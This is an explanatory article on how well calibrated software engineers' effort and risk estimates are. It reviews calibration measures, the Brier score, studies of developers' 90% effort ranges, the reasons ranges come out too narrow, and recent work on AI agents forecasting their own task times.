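# How well calibrated are engineers' own risk estimates in software and AI projects?

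## What does it mean for a risk estimate to be well calibrated?

A person's risk estimates are well calibrated if the events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. Checking forecasts this way developed in meteorology, but it applies to anyone who estimates how likely something is. Software and AI engineers often have to do this. Customers ask them when the work will be finished, managers ask whether the new release is safe to install, and the public has started to ask whether an AI system could do serious harm.

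Engineers' risk estimates take several forms, which differ most in how soon anyone can check them. An estimate of effort or cost is a number of hours or a sum of money, and the team can check it when the job ends. The chance that a code change breaks something is a probability, and a team that ships changes every day sees hundreds of outcomes a year. An estimate of an incident's severity, such as how many users lose service or how much money goes missing, can be checked only if an incident occurs. The chance of a disaster, such as the loss of a spacecraft or a mass poisoning planned with an AI model's help, is usually so small that no record is long enough to test the estimate. Good results on everyday estimates are therefore weak evidence about estimates of disaster.

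### Checking a probability

If a weather service gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that one day can't show whether the forecast was wrong. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of calibration methods, explains that an 80% forecast means it should rain on about 80% of the days with similar conditions. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, and checking it means grouping them by stated probability and counting how often it rained in each group.

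The survey reproduces an early example, a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained in eight of those cases, or 53%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have expected about seven, so the apparent slight underestimate could easily be due to chance. Small groups often cause this problem in calibration studies.

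### Checking a range

Developers more often give an effort range: a minimum and a maximum for the work a task will take, with a level of confidence attached. Researchers call this a prediction interval. A project manager might be 90% sure that a job will need between 8,000 and 12,000 hours. The basic measure is the hit rate:

hit rate = number of ranges that contain the actual value ÷ number of ranges

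calibration gap = hit rate − stated confidence

Suppose a developer gives 100 effort ranges at 90% confidence, and 68 of them contain the actual effort. The hit rate is 68%, so the gap (hit rate minus stated confidence) is −22 percentage points.

A low hit rate is stronger evidence of poor calibration when it comes from more ranges. Suppose a developer gives 90% ranges for twenty tasks and twelve of them contain the outcome. A calibrated developer would expect eighteen. The chance of a calibrated developer getting exactly *k* hits in twenty is C(20, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(20−*k*), where C(20, *k*) counts the ways of choosing which *k* ranges succeed. Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 12 gives about 0.0004, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Seventeen hits would be consistent with good calibration, since a calibrated developer gets seventeen or fewer about one time in three. A 60% hit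 rate from only five ranges would be weak evidence, because a calibrated developer gets three or fewer hits out of five about 8% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't, since one late supplier can delay them all. In the extreme case where the twenty ranges are either all right or all wrong, a perfectly calibrated developer would have a one in ten chance of missing them all. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who learn every earlier outcome before making the next judgement should always expect to be calibrated, because they can use early misses to adjust later ranges. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. The figure of 4 in 10,000 is therefore reasonable for a developer who finishes each task before estimating the next, but may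 be much too low for one who estimates all twenty at the start of a project.

A high hit rate, meanwhile, is easy to get. A range of one hour to 100,000 hours will contain the actual effort of almost any task, and it is useless for planning. For this reason Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, a set of studies of software effort ranges, also measured the width of each range against the size of the job:

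relative width = (maximum − minimum) ÷ estimated most likely effort

An estimate of 10,000 hours with a range of 8,000 to 12,000 has a relative width of 0.4, which is the width of the range divided by the estimate. If two developers have similar hit rates but one gives ranges half as wide, that developer's ranges are more useful to a planner. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, divides by the midpoint of the range instead of the estimate. For a range of 8,000 to 20,000 hours around the same estimate, the first formula gives 1.2 and the second about 0.86, so widths from different studies may not be directly comparable.

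Estimators can have a correct hit rate and ranges of moderate width while knowing little about the project they are estimating. Jørgensen gives the example of a company that knows that 90% of its projects of a certain type have taken less than 1,000 hours. It could quote 1,000 hours as the 90% limit for every new project of that type and stay calibrated as long as its business didn't change, without examining any of them. Someone who does know the projects should give narrow ranges for the predictable ones and wide ranges for the others, so that wider ranges go with larger estimation errors. When Jørgensen compared 28 software professionals in two groups, the better-calibrated group gave wider ranges, but range width was not related to estimation error to any useful degree in either group.

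Forecasts can be both well calibrated and precise. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, asked two experienced forecasters in Denver for 50% and 75% ranges for the day's high or the night's low. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% ranges 73.5% of the time. Ranges drawn from the previous five years of records, without the forecasters' knowledge of the particular day, were less reliable and more than twice as wide (about 15°F against 6°F at the 50% level).

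### Telling the risky cases from the safe ones

A probability estimate can be well calibrated and still useless, just as a range can be too wide to help. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on the theory of forecasting, gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The second lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event occurs.

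The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. The forecaster who is always right scores 0, and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, a study of American rain forecasts, split the score into parts that are easier to interpret:

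Brier score = difficulty + calibration penalty − credit for discrimination

The difficulty term depends only on how common the event is. If the event happens in a share *b* of cases, the term is *b* × (1 − *b*). The penalty is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when that probability was given. The credit is the average squared gap between those frequencies and *b*.

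In a hypothetical example, a team ships 100 releases and ten fail. Twenty of the releases change the payment system, and eight of those fail. Three engineers give the following forecasts.

| Stated chance of failure | Difficulty | Calibration penalty | Credit for discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every release | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 40% for payment releases, 2.5% for the rest | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
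| 80% for payment releases, 2.5% for the rest | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.0225 | 0.0995 |

The engineer who said 80% knew exactly which releases were risky, but still scored worse than a colleague who gave the same number every time. A manager could correct the engineer's forecasts by reading "80%" as 40%. The colleague's constant 10% couldn't be improved this way because it doesn't distinguish one release from another.

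A low Brier score for a rare failure means little unless it is compared with the score for always predicting "no". Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, checked 26 years of official American solar flare forecasts. Flares of the strongest class, X, occurred on only 254 of 9,828 days. Predicting "no flare" every day would have scored 0.026, which looks close to perfect. The official day-ahead forecasts scored 0.02, but a user who treated a forecast of 50% or more as a warning would have been warned on only 8% of the days with an X-class flare.

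### Overconfidence and over-optimism

People often confuse overconfidence with over-optimism. Estimates are overconfident when the ranges are too narrow, or the probabilities too extreme, for the accuracy achieved. They are over-optimistic when the central estimate is too favourable, such as too few hours or too low a risk.

Suppose a developer estimates that ten tasks will take 100 hours each, with a 90% range of 90 to 110 hours. Five of the tasks take 80 hours and five take 120. The total is the 1,000 hours the developer estimated, so the estimates were not over-optimistic overall. But the developer was overconfident, because none of the ten ranges contained the actual time.

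For over-optimism there is a real case. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, had 35 business students each build a spreadsheet alone from a written problem and then state the chance that they had made an error in it. The average answer was 18%. In fact 86% of them had made one. (Panko's title calls this overconfidence, as much of the psychological literature does. Here it counts as over-optimism, because the stated risk was too low.)

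Ranges can also be too optimistic even when their hit rate is correct. Jørgensen and Teigen's group checks for this by subtracting the middle of the range from the actual effort and dividing by the range's full width. The result is 0 at the middle, −0.5 at the minimum and 0.5 at the maximum. If a company's 90% ranges contain the actual effort 90% of the time but the median result is 0.3, jobs typically end up near the maximum, and the company needs to move its ranges upwards rather than widen them.

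### Which professions are well calibrated?

Weather forecasters are the standard example. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational and experimental results that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

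Reliability is a matter of degree. Among the 1.4 million Weather Service forecasts that Bickel and colleagues collected between 2008 and 2010, the average stated chance of rain was about 18%, and it rained about 22% of the time. Most of the individual probability values failed a strict statistical test of calibration. With so many forecasts, a gap of about one percentage point can be enough to fail, and the test is stricter than it should be because it treats the forecasts as independent. The researchers counted missing forecasts as 0%, but the service generally leaves out 10% forecasts too, which probably explains some of the gap between 18% and 22%. Errors of this size would matter little to an engineering team.

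Expert bridge players are the other usual example. Panko cites work by Wagenaar and Keren, who found that these players were well calibrated, but that blackjack dealers, who see far more cards than most gamblers, judged their own game no better than lay people did. Bridge experts analyse their finished hands in detail, which dealers have no reason to do. The psychologist James Shanteau, whom Panko also cites, compared many occupations and similarly concluded that experts tend to be well calibrated only where they get consistent and detailed feedback on their errors.

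Playing a lot of bridge does not seem to be enough to make someone well calibrated. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, collected 2,318 predictions from 190 amateurs at tournaments in Warsaw. After the bidding on each deal, the players privately wrote down the chance that the side that won the bidding would take the number of tricks it had promised. That side succeeded about 75% of the time when players thought success almost certain, and about 40% of the time when they thought it nearly impossible. At some tournaments the researchers offered prize money for accuracy, which made no difference, although the sums were small and only three players per tournament could win them. The players learned the result of every deal within minutes, but they presumably lacked the habit of stating a probability and later checking how such estimates had turned out.

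The good forecasters make many predictions of the same kind and promptly receive a recorded outcome for each. Even under these conditions, forecasts of rare events can be poorly calibrated. The solar flare forecasters whom Camporeale and Berger studied issued a forecast every day for decades. Their day-ahead probabilities were generally well calibrated for the weaker, more common M-class flares. Their probabilities for the rare X-class flares were overconfident, especially when they were above 20%.

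Most software engineers are worse placed than that office to check their estimates, even for routine work. Jørgensen and colleagues searched more than 100 projects at six organisations for effort ranges that they could compare with the hours actually spent. About 30% of the projects had ranges for individual activities, and only three had logged the hours in a way that allowed a comparison, after some splitting and merging of the data. Developers on the other projects could hardly have found out whether their ranges were any good, and estimates made with so little feedback seem unlikely to be accurate.

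## How often do developers' effort ranges contain the actual effort?

Developers' effort ranges contain the actual effort much less often than the developers expect. In most of the published studies, ranges that people gave with roughly 90% confidence or more contained the actual effort between a third and two thirds of the time. The studies are few and small, and most of the professionals in them seem to have worked in Norway.

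The earliest study, *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997), asked advanced programming students how long they would take to write specific pieces of software. Each task needed less than a week. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, the students' 98% ranges contained the actual effort only about 60% of the time. Some estimates were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but in both cases the ranges were much too narrow.

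The students therefore gave a one-in-fifty chance to something that happened about two times in five. Missing the range was common and the students only thought it was rare, so this isn't evidence about events that are actually rare.

It is unclear whether training helped. Jørgensen and colleagues report that the hit rate rose to about 70%, still far below 98%, when the students were trained to set a good minimum and maximum and gave these explicit attention. But Connolly and Dean, in their abstract, list training among the things that made no difference to how narrow the ranges were.

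Professionals have done about as badly on small tasks. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, describe an experiment in which twelve software professionals gave 90% ranges for thirty past maintenance tasks. On the first ten tasks, 64% of the ranges contained the actual effort. The rate rose on later tasks, since they learned the actual effort after each one.

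### Ranges for the parts of a project

People may estimate differently in an experiment than when they plan their own work, so Jørgensen and colleagues also examined effort ranges from real projects. Only three industrial projects had usable records. The developers had estimated their own tasks, and the project leader had adjusted any figures that looked unrealistic. The ranges contained the actual effort for 16 of the 49 activities, with hit rates of 33%, 44% and 21% on the three projects.

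The developers on these projects didn't state a numerical confidence level. They gave a minimum and a maximum on the understanding that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside them. We therefore can't say exactly how overconfident they were, but their ranges were still too narrow. Even if they had meant only 50% confidence, a very generous reading of "very unlikely", well-calibrated ranges would have had only about a 1% chance of producing 16 hits or fewer, assuming the activities were independent.

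Total effort on the three projects differed from the estimate by only 15%, 6% and 13%, because the errors on individual activities largely cancelled out. Activities even had a slight tendency to take less than the minimum, so these developers were overconfident but not over-optimistic. Their ranges needed to be wider at both ends, so raising all their estimates would not have fixed the problem.

The same researchers collected 195 activities from thirteen student projects at the University of Oslo, each lasting about three months. The students did state 90% confidence, but their average hit rate was 62%, and only three of the thirteen projects exceeded 75%. They still did better than the professionals, probably because their ranges were about twice as wide relative to the estimates (1.1 on average, against 0.5). Their course had also taught them about overconfidence.

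The projects gave no sign that a narrow range marks a task the developer understands well. In the industrial projects, the median relative width was 0.51 for ranges that contained the actual effort and 0.54 for ranges that missed it. The correlations between width and estimation error were 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. With only 12 to 19 activities per project, a correlation would have to be around 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. But Jørgensen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of maintenance work with a similar result. In that study, a rule based only on whether a task was large or small predicted major unexpected problems better than the maintainers did.

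### Ranges for a whole project

Jørgensen and colleagues paid the Norwegian division of an international e-commerce developer to have twenty of its professionals estimate the effort for a whole project. They worked in five teams, each with an engagement manager (who handles contracts and customers), a project manager, a user interaction designer and a software developer. Everyone read the specification of a project the company had already finished but none of them knew. Each person privately wrote down the most likely effort and a 90% range. The team then discussed the project and agreed on a joint estimate.

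The company had originally estimated the project at 1,240 hours, and it had actually taken about 2,400. One of the five teams gave these figures:

| Estimator | Most likely effort (hours) | 90% range (hours) | Relative width | Contains 2,400? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement manager | 1,550 | 1,000–4,000 | 1.94 | Yes |
| Project manager | 1,820 | 1,400–2,200 | 0.44 | No |
| User interaction designer | 1,140 | 1,010–1,592 | 0.51 | No |
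| Software developer | 585 | 400–700 | 0.51 | No |
| Whole team | 1,500 | 1,200–2,500 | 0.87 | Yes |

The project manager's single estimate was the closest of the five, but the top of the range was 200 hours below the actual effort. The engagement manager's estimate was further off, but the range was wide enough to include the actual effort. The developer's maximum was less than a third of the actual effort.

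All twenty individual estimates of the most likely effort were too low, averaging 1,088 hours against an actual effort of 2,400. Only two of the twenty individual ranges (10%) contained the actual effort. Both came from engagement managers, giving that group a hit rate of 40%, compared with 0% for project managers, designers and developers. Two of the five team ranges contained the actual effort. The team ranges were no wider than the individual ones, but they were centred on higher estimates, averaging 1,548 hours.

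There is only thin evidence that engagement managers are better at this than developers, because there were five people in each role and only two hits in total. If role made no difference, both hits would still come from engagement managers about one time in five.

A more serious weakness of the 10% figure is that all twenty ranges were tested against the same outcome. If the project had been unusually unlucky, even sensible ranges could all have missed. The project's leader told the researchers that there had been no exceptional problems, but the researchers still warned that repeating the project might take a different number of hours.

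The published estimates show that many of the ranges had to miss, whatever the actual effort was. One developer's range was 110 to 400 hours and another's was 900 to 1,200, so no outcome could fall inside both. At most eleven of the twenty individual ranges overlap at any point, which happens between 1,010 and 1,080 hours, so the hit rate could not have exceeded 55%. The specification may have been unusually hard to interpret, but a 90% range should allow for that too.

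In a separate study, *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen recruited seven teams from the Norwegian branch of a large IT consultancy, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers. Each team gave effort ranges for two of the company's own completed projects, which had taken 1,340 and 766 hours, and then stated the probability that each range contained the actual effort. The average stated probability was 86%, but only six of the fourteen ranges (43%) contained the actual effort.

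This time, ten of the fourteen estimates exceeded the actual effort, possibly because both projects were smaller than the company's usual ones. Of the eight ranges that missed, six had a minimum that was too high and two had a maximum that was too low. Three of the eight missed by less than 10% of the actual effort, so slightly wider ranges would have raised the hit rate to 64%, still well below 86%.

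### Are developers usually too optimistic?

The direction of the error differed across the range studies. Estimates were far too low for the 2,400-hour project, mostly too high for the consultancy's two small projects, and about right on average for the 49 industrial activities. Surveys cover many more projects but usually record a single estimate for each rather than a range.

Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys and concluded that 60% to 80% of projects run over budget or schedule. They put the average effort or cost overrun at 30% to 40%. The best-known figure is an 89% average cost overrun, from the Standish Group's 1994 "Chaos Report". Moløkken and Jørgensen doubted it, partly because the questionnaire seemed to offer no way to record that a project had finished ahead of plan. The Standish Group also refused to explain how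 it had chosen its projects.

None of the other surveys used a random sample, and their known response rates ranged from about 23% to 51%. Most relied on managers to report their own overruns. Their detailed results also differ a lot. In one, 58% of projects had cost overruns of more than 20%, while in another only 28% had overruns of 10% or more.

Later work gives similar averages. *A Survey on Software Estimation in the Norwegian Industry* (Molokken-Ostvold, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2004) reports an average effort overrun of 41% across 52 projects at 18 companies, based on interviews with managers. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, an *IEEE Software* article republished by InfoQ, reports an average of around 30% and little sign of improvement since the 1980s.

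Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) pointed out that their survey measured overruns against the effort the software provider thought most likely. Budgets typically include a buffer on top of that estimate, so customers probably went over budget by much less than 30%.

For effort ranges, however, the most likely effort is the right comparison. In the study of the 2,400-hour project, the width of a team's range was on average half the team's estimate. If a range of that width were centred on the estimate, its maximum would be 25% above the estimate, so a project with an average overrun of 30% would fall outside it. Over-optimism about whole projects could therefore push many outcomes past the maximum, even if the ranges were wide enough to cover ordinary errors in both directions.

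### How wide would the ranges need to be?

Two large collections of task records show how far actual effort tends to fall from the estimate, which gives an idea of how wide a 90% range would have to be. Both contain single estimates rather than ranges, so they can't be used to calculate hit rates.

The smaller dataset comes from SiP, a British software company. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, analysed about 10,000 estimates that 22 developers made between 2004 and 2014. In most cases the person who made the estimate also did the work. The company discussed its estimates at weekly meetings, but adding each developer's growing experience to the statistical models of estimate accuracy did not noticeably improve the models.

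The larger collection, CESAW, covers 61,817 tasks from 45 projects in areas such as avionics and business software. Its developers used an electronic stopwatch to log their time. Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, found that the estimates explained 52% of the variation in actual time, compared with just over 70% at SiP. (Both figures come from models fitted on a logarithmic scale.)

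In a blog post on both collections, Shape of Code's *Over/under estimation factor for ‘most estimates’* (2022), Jones reports that 30% of SiP tasks took longer than estimated, 33% took less time and 37% took exactly the estimated time. From a fitted model, he calculated how far the actual effort typically strays from the estimate. For a task with an estimate of 10 hours, the results are approximately:

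| Data | Range for about 68% of tasks | Range for about 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SiP | 4.6 to 20 hours | 2.5 to 41 hours |
| CESAW | 2.9 to 24 hours | 1 to 65 hours |

The model assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under that assumption, a 90% range for a 10-hour SiP task would run from about 3 to 32 hours, a relative width of about 2.9. Using different data, Jørgensen and colleagues calculated that the ranges in one of their three industrial projects would have needed an average relative width of about 3.0 to capture 90% of the outcomes. The developers' actual ranges had an average relative width of 0.35.

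The agreement may be partly luck, because a bell curve poorly describes data in which more than a third of the estimates are exactly right. Some of those exact matches may exist only because SiP's developers usually entered their hours from memory at the end of the day and rounded them. The CESAW times should be more precise, and they imply even wider ranges, although the companies and the work also differed.

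These widths also apply to someone who knows nothing about a task except its estimate. A developer who could tell which tasks were predictable could give narrower ranges for them, but the industrial projects suggest that developers can't do this very well.

At SiP, small estimates tended to be too low and large ones too high. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, while those estimated at 100 hours took 63. Part of this pattern would appear even if developers had no bias, because the largest estimates in any collection will include many that are large by mistake. SiP's 100-hour tasks are therefore not good evidence that developers overestimate big jobs in general, and most of the surveys that looked at project size found larger overruns on larger projects.

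### Newer studies and AI-assisted work

Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, found 65 papers on biases of judgement in the field, only 16 of which dealt with overconfidence. There seems to be no study since 2020 that compares developers' effort ranges with actual effort. In more recent research, including research on work done with AI, developers give a single figure rather than a range.

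In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial of AI coding tools, developers forecast how long each of 246 tasks would take. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 when they were allowed to use AI and 0.59 when they weren't, a difference small enough to be chance. So the developers could tell longer tasks from shorter ones moderately well in both conditions, even though they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up. The correlation can't show whether their forecasts were too long or too short, since it would be the same if every task had taken twice as long as forecast.

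AI models can make such forecasts too. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* compared estimates by its model Claude with human estimates and with tracked time on software tasks, and called the results promising. *Your AI pilot measures developer productivity wrong*, by the software company Zartis, gives the rank correlation with actual time as 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for those of experienced people. Both sets of estimates roughly ranked the tasks by how long they took, and the human ranking was slightly better.

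AI agents tend to overestimate their own running time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit. The tasks included coding, computer use and research.

| Agent's model | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast (minutes) | Median actual time (minutes) | Typical error |
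|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 | 6 | factor of 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 | 10 | factor of 2.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 | 13 | factor of 2.6 |

For comparison, about two thirds of SiP's human estimates were within a factor of two, though the tasks were different and the agents were forecasting elapsed time rather than working hours. An earlier test, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), found that language models overestimated their own time by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. The models may have been drawing on how long people take. The newer agents make some distinction between their own time and people's. In a preliminary experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, two agents estimated that a skilled professional would take three to four times longer than they would.

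Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average for both short and long tasks, so a planner could remove most of the bias by dividing them by three. The errors would still vary from task to task, and a planner would need a range to allow for that. Neither study collected ranges from the agents, so it is unknown how often such ranges would contain the actual effort.

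## Why do developers give ranges that are too narrow?

A range can miss the actual effort because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. Researchers have offered explanations for both. Developers may make ranges too narrow because they ignore the confidence level, want to look competent or rarely learn how their earlier ranges turned out. They may place ranges too low because they forget some of the work or understate it on purpose. Customers may also pick the projects with the lowest estimates. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they need different remedies. For example, training can't remove an incentive to give a low figure.

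The direction of the misses helps to separate the causes. On the three industrial projects, some ranges were too high and others too low, so low estimates can't be the main explanation there. On the 2,400-hour project, every range that missed was too low.

### Ignoring the confidence level

A 99% range should be much wider than a 50% range for the same task. To see whether estimators allow for this, Jørgensen and colleagues gave 105 programming students the same short specification and asked each for an estimate and a range. The students were in four groups, which differed only in the confidence level the researchers requested.

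| Requested confidence | Students | Median relative width | Width implied by a normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The last column assumes that the 50% group's width was right and that the possible outcomes follow a normal curve. The students never wrote the program, so nobody knows which width was right. But the four widths can't all have been right, and the students who needed the widest ranges gave ranges no wider than the other students did.

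Professional developers also gave ranges of similar width when asked for different confidence levels. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen describes hiring 62 developers at their ordinary rates to estimate a system that recommends running shoes. One group had to give a 98% range and the other an 80% range. The instructions explained the percentages as frequencies, so 98% meant being right in about 98 out of 100 similar situations. The median relative width was 0.44 for the 98% group and 0.40 for the 80% group.

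Jørgensen calculated from past estimation errors on 42 projects and 443 smaller tasks that a 98% range should be about 2.5 times as wide as an 80% range. If the 80% group's ranges were the right width, the other group's width should have been about 1.0. The standard deviation of the widths was only 0.26 in each group, so the experiment was very unlikely to miss a difference that large, though it could have missed a small one.

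Jørgensen concludes that "overconfidence" may be the wrong name for the error. If developers ignore the requested 98% confidence level, a narrow range doesn't show that they are 98% sure of it. Studies outside software suggest the same. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, found that people's confidence in their own ranges did not change with the level the experimenters requested. Dorst and Mandelkern, in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, describe a study in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated, on average, that six were correct.

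Some software professionals, however, do seem to believe in their narrow ranges. The seven consultancy teams stated their confidence only after setting their ranges, and on average it was still twice their hit rate. Some developers Jørgensen and colleagues interviewed even saw their minimum and maximum as absolute limits, which implies more than 90% confidence.

*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a client that offered to split the cost of any overrun equally with its IT consultancy. The consultancy instead proposed that the client pay a larger share of the first 30% of overrun and nothing beyond that. It apparently thought a larger overrun was extremely unlikely, and it lost a lot of money. This is a single case, and people probably remember it because it ended badly, but the consultancy had good reason to think carefully about its maximum.

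If developers ignore the confidence level, asking for 99% instead of 90% will not produce wider ranges. Explaining the percentage more clearly is unlikely to help much either, since Jørgensen's instructions already did that. A method that calculates the range from past errors should work better, because nobody has to judge what 90% confidence feels like. The problem also affects planning methods such as PERT, which calculates a whole project's uncertainty from the minimum and maximum for each task. That calculation is only meaningful if the ranges match their stated confidence.

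### Looking competent

A developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that managers would take very wide ranges as "a total lack of competence". The researchers then tested whether this fear was justified by showing 37 software professionals, all with some experience of managing projects, the records of two imaginary developers. Both developers had given the same estimates of most likely effort for five tasks, claimed 90% confidence in their ranges and needed the same actual hours. One gave narrow ranges, three of which contained the actual effort. The other gave ranges that were about three times as wide in total, four of which contained the actual effort.

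The 37 professionals had just had a short lesson on ranges and confidence levels. Of these, 35 preferred the developer who gave narrow ranges, and 29 thought this developer knew more about the tasks. Only 11 thought the same developer knew more about the uncertainty, while 17 chose the other developer.

Their choice is partly reasonable, because three hits out of five and four out of five are too similar to show which developer is better calibrated, and a narrow range is more useful to a project manager. But the wide ranges had an average relative width of only about 2.3, less than the roughly 2.9 that the SiP records imply for a 90% range. Managers who reject even these ranges are unlikely to get realistic ones.

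The professionals objected less to low stated confidence. In a second comparison, the two developers gave identical ranges, which contained the actual value three times out of five, but one developer claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%. Fifteen professionals preferred the developer who claimed 90%, and fourteen preferred the one who claimed 60%. Developers may therefore find it easier to admit to 60% confidence in a range than to widen it.

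Dorst and Mandelkern defend narrow ranges as a sensible habit from ordinary conversation. A guest who expects to arrive for dinner at about 5:30 could say "between 5 and 8", which is more likely to be true than "about 5:30" but useless to the host. One reader of their essay replied that people could still widen their ranges when someone explicitly asks for a 90% range. Other evidence also suggests that the problem goes beyond conversational habits. *True overconfidence in interval estimates*, a study of knowledge questions and financial charts, found overconfidence that was hard to reconcile with rational behaviour, even on tasks where no participant could know more than another.

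It is hard to say how much software developers narrow their ranges to look competent. The Oslo students may have given wider ranges than the professionals because nobody expected precision from students, or because of what they had learned about overconfidence. The experiment with the imaginary developers shows what managers prefer, but not how much developers narrow their ranges in response.

If this explanation is right, training developers will achieve little unless managers change what they reward. A developer who learned to give realistic ranges could lose work to a colleague who hadn't. If managers paid for a correct hit rate, developers could game it. Dorst points out that someone who wants exactly nine hits out of ten can give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one.

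Rewards for accurate single estimates can backfire too. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people could earn $2 for predicting their working time to within a minute and $4 for predicting it to within 30 seconds. Their predictions were higher and less accurate than those of people offered nothing. At one company, project leaders with a similar incentive raised their estimates and then worked less productively, so that the actual time matched their estimates.

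### Missing feedback

Most developers have no records to check their ranges against, as the search of more than 100 projects showed. Jørgensen and colleagues note that when developers do get feedback, it often comes at the end of a project, when they may have forgotten their assumptions. They can then blame a miss on changed requirements and keep trusting the original range. The project managers the researchers interviewed were mostly unaware that ranges tend to be too narrow.

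Memory is a less reliable guide to past effort than records. In *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke had twenty professionals estimate and complete five programming tasks, and asked them a year later how long the tasks had taken. The more optimistic estimators tended to recall their actual effort less accurately. Poor memory may have made them optimistic, or their optimism may have led them to remember the work as quicker than it was. Much of the variation in optimism seemed to be random.

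Missing feedback better explains why developers keep giving ranges that are too narrow than why they start doing so. Developers who never check their ranges could just as easily keep making them too wide, so there must be another cause, such as the wish to look competent.

Developers should therefore improve with prompt, recorded feedback, but not with experience alone. This fits the professionals who improved over the thirty maintenance tasks, and SiP's developers, whose estimates did not clearly improve with experience. SiP's developers might still have become better at judging uncertainty, which single estimates don't measure.

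### Forgotten work

A developer can estimate a project by listing its tasks and adding up the hours, which psychologists call the inside view, or by looking at how long similar projects took, which they call the outside view. Suppose a developer lists the tasks for a new payment page and gets 60 hours, but the company's last ten payment pages took between 70 and 200 hours. The past totals include hours lost to problems such as a bank's late reply or a form that a colleague had to rewrite, but the developer's list includes those hours only if the developer thinks of such problems.

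Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that estimators underestimated the 2,400-hour project partly because they forgot some of the work. The software developers broke the work down in much more detail than the engagement managers and user interaction designers did, yet gave the lowest estimates, averaging 665 hours compared with the engagement managers' 1,487.

Forgotten activities would also explain why the estimates were roughly unbiased for the 49 industrial activities but very low for the 2,400-hour project. Forgetting an activity lowers the estimate for the whole project but doesn't affect the estimates for the activities on the list. However, the two studies involved different projects and estimators, so other differences could have produced the same pattern.

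The developers' figures may also have been low because they normally estimated only their own work, and in the experiment they calculated the total from its usual share of a project. Programming and unit testing typically made up about half of a project, so a developer who underestimated them by 300 hours would have underestimated the whole project by 600 hours. A less detailed breakdown was not enough to give good ranges either. The designers' estimates averaged 1,204 hours, half of the actual effort, and none of their five ranges contained the actual figure.

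If forgotten work is the cause, records of similar projects should improve both the estimate and the range. The article on InfoQ also recommends checklists of activities that a company's developers often forget. Asking for a more detailed breakdown could make developers more confident even though the list still omits the forgotten work. Listing risks can have a similar effect. Widening the ranges would capture more of the outcomes but leave the central estimate too low.

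### Deliberate understatement

Some people knowingly give low estimates so that a customer or their own management will approve a project. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a survey in which 66% of IT professionals said they had lied about cost or time predictions. In another study, IT professionals thought that deliberate distortion was rare but that managers often demanded lower estimates without suggesting how to reduce the work. Both samples were small, and it is unclear what the respondents counted as a lie.

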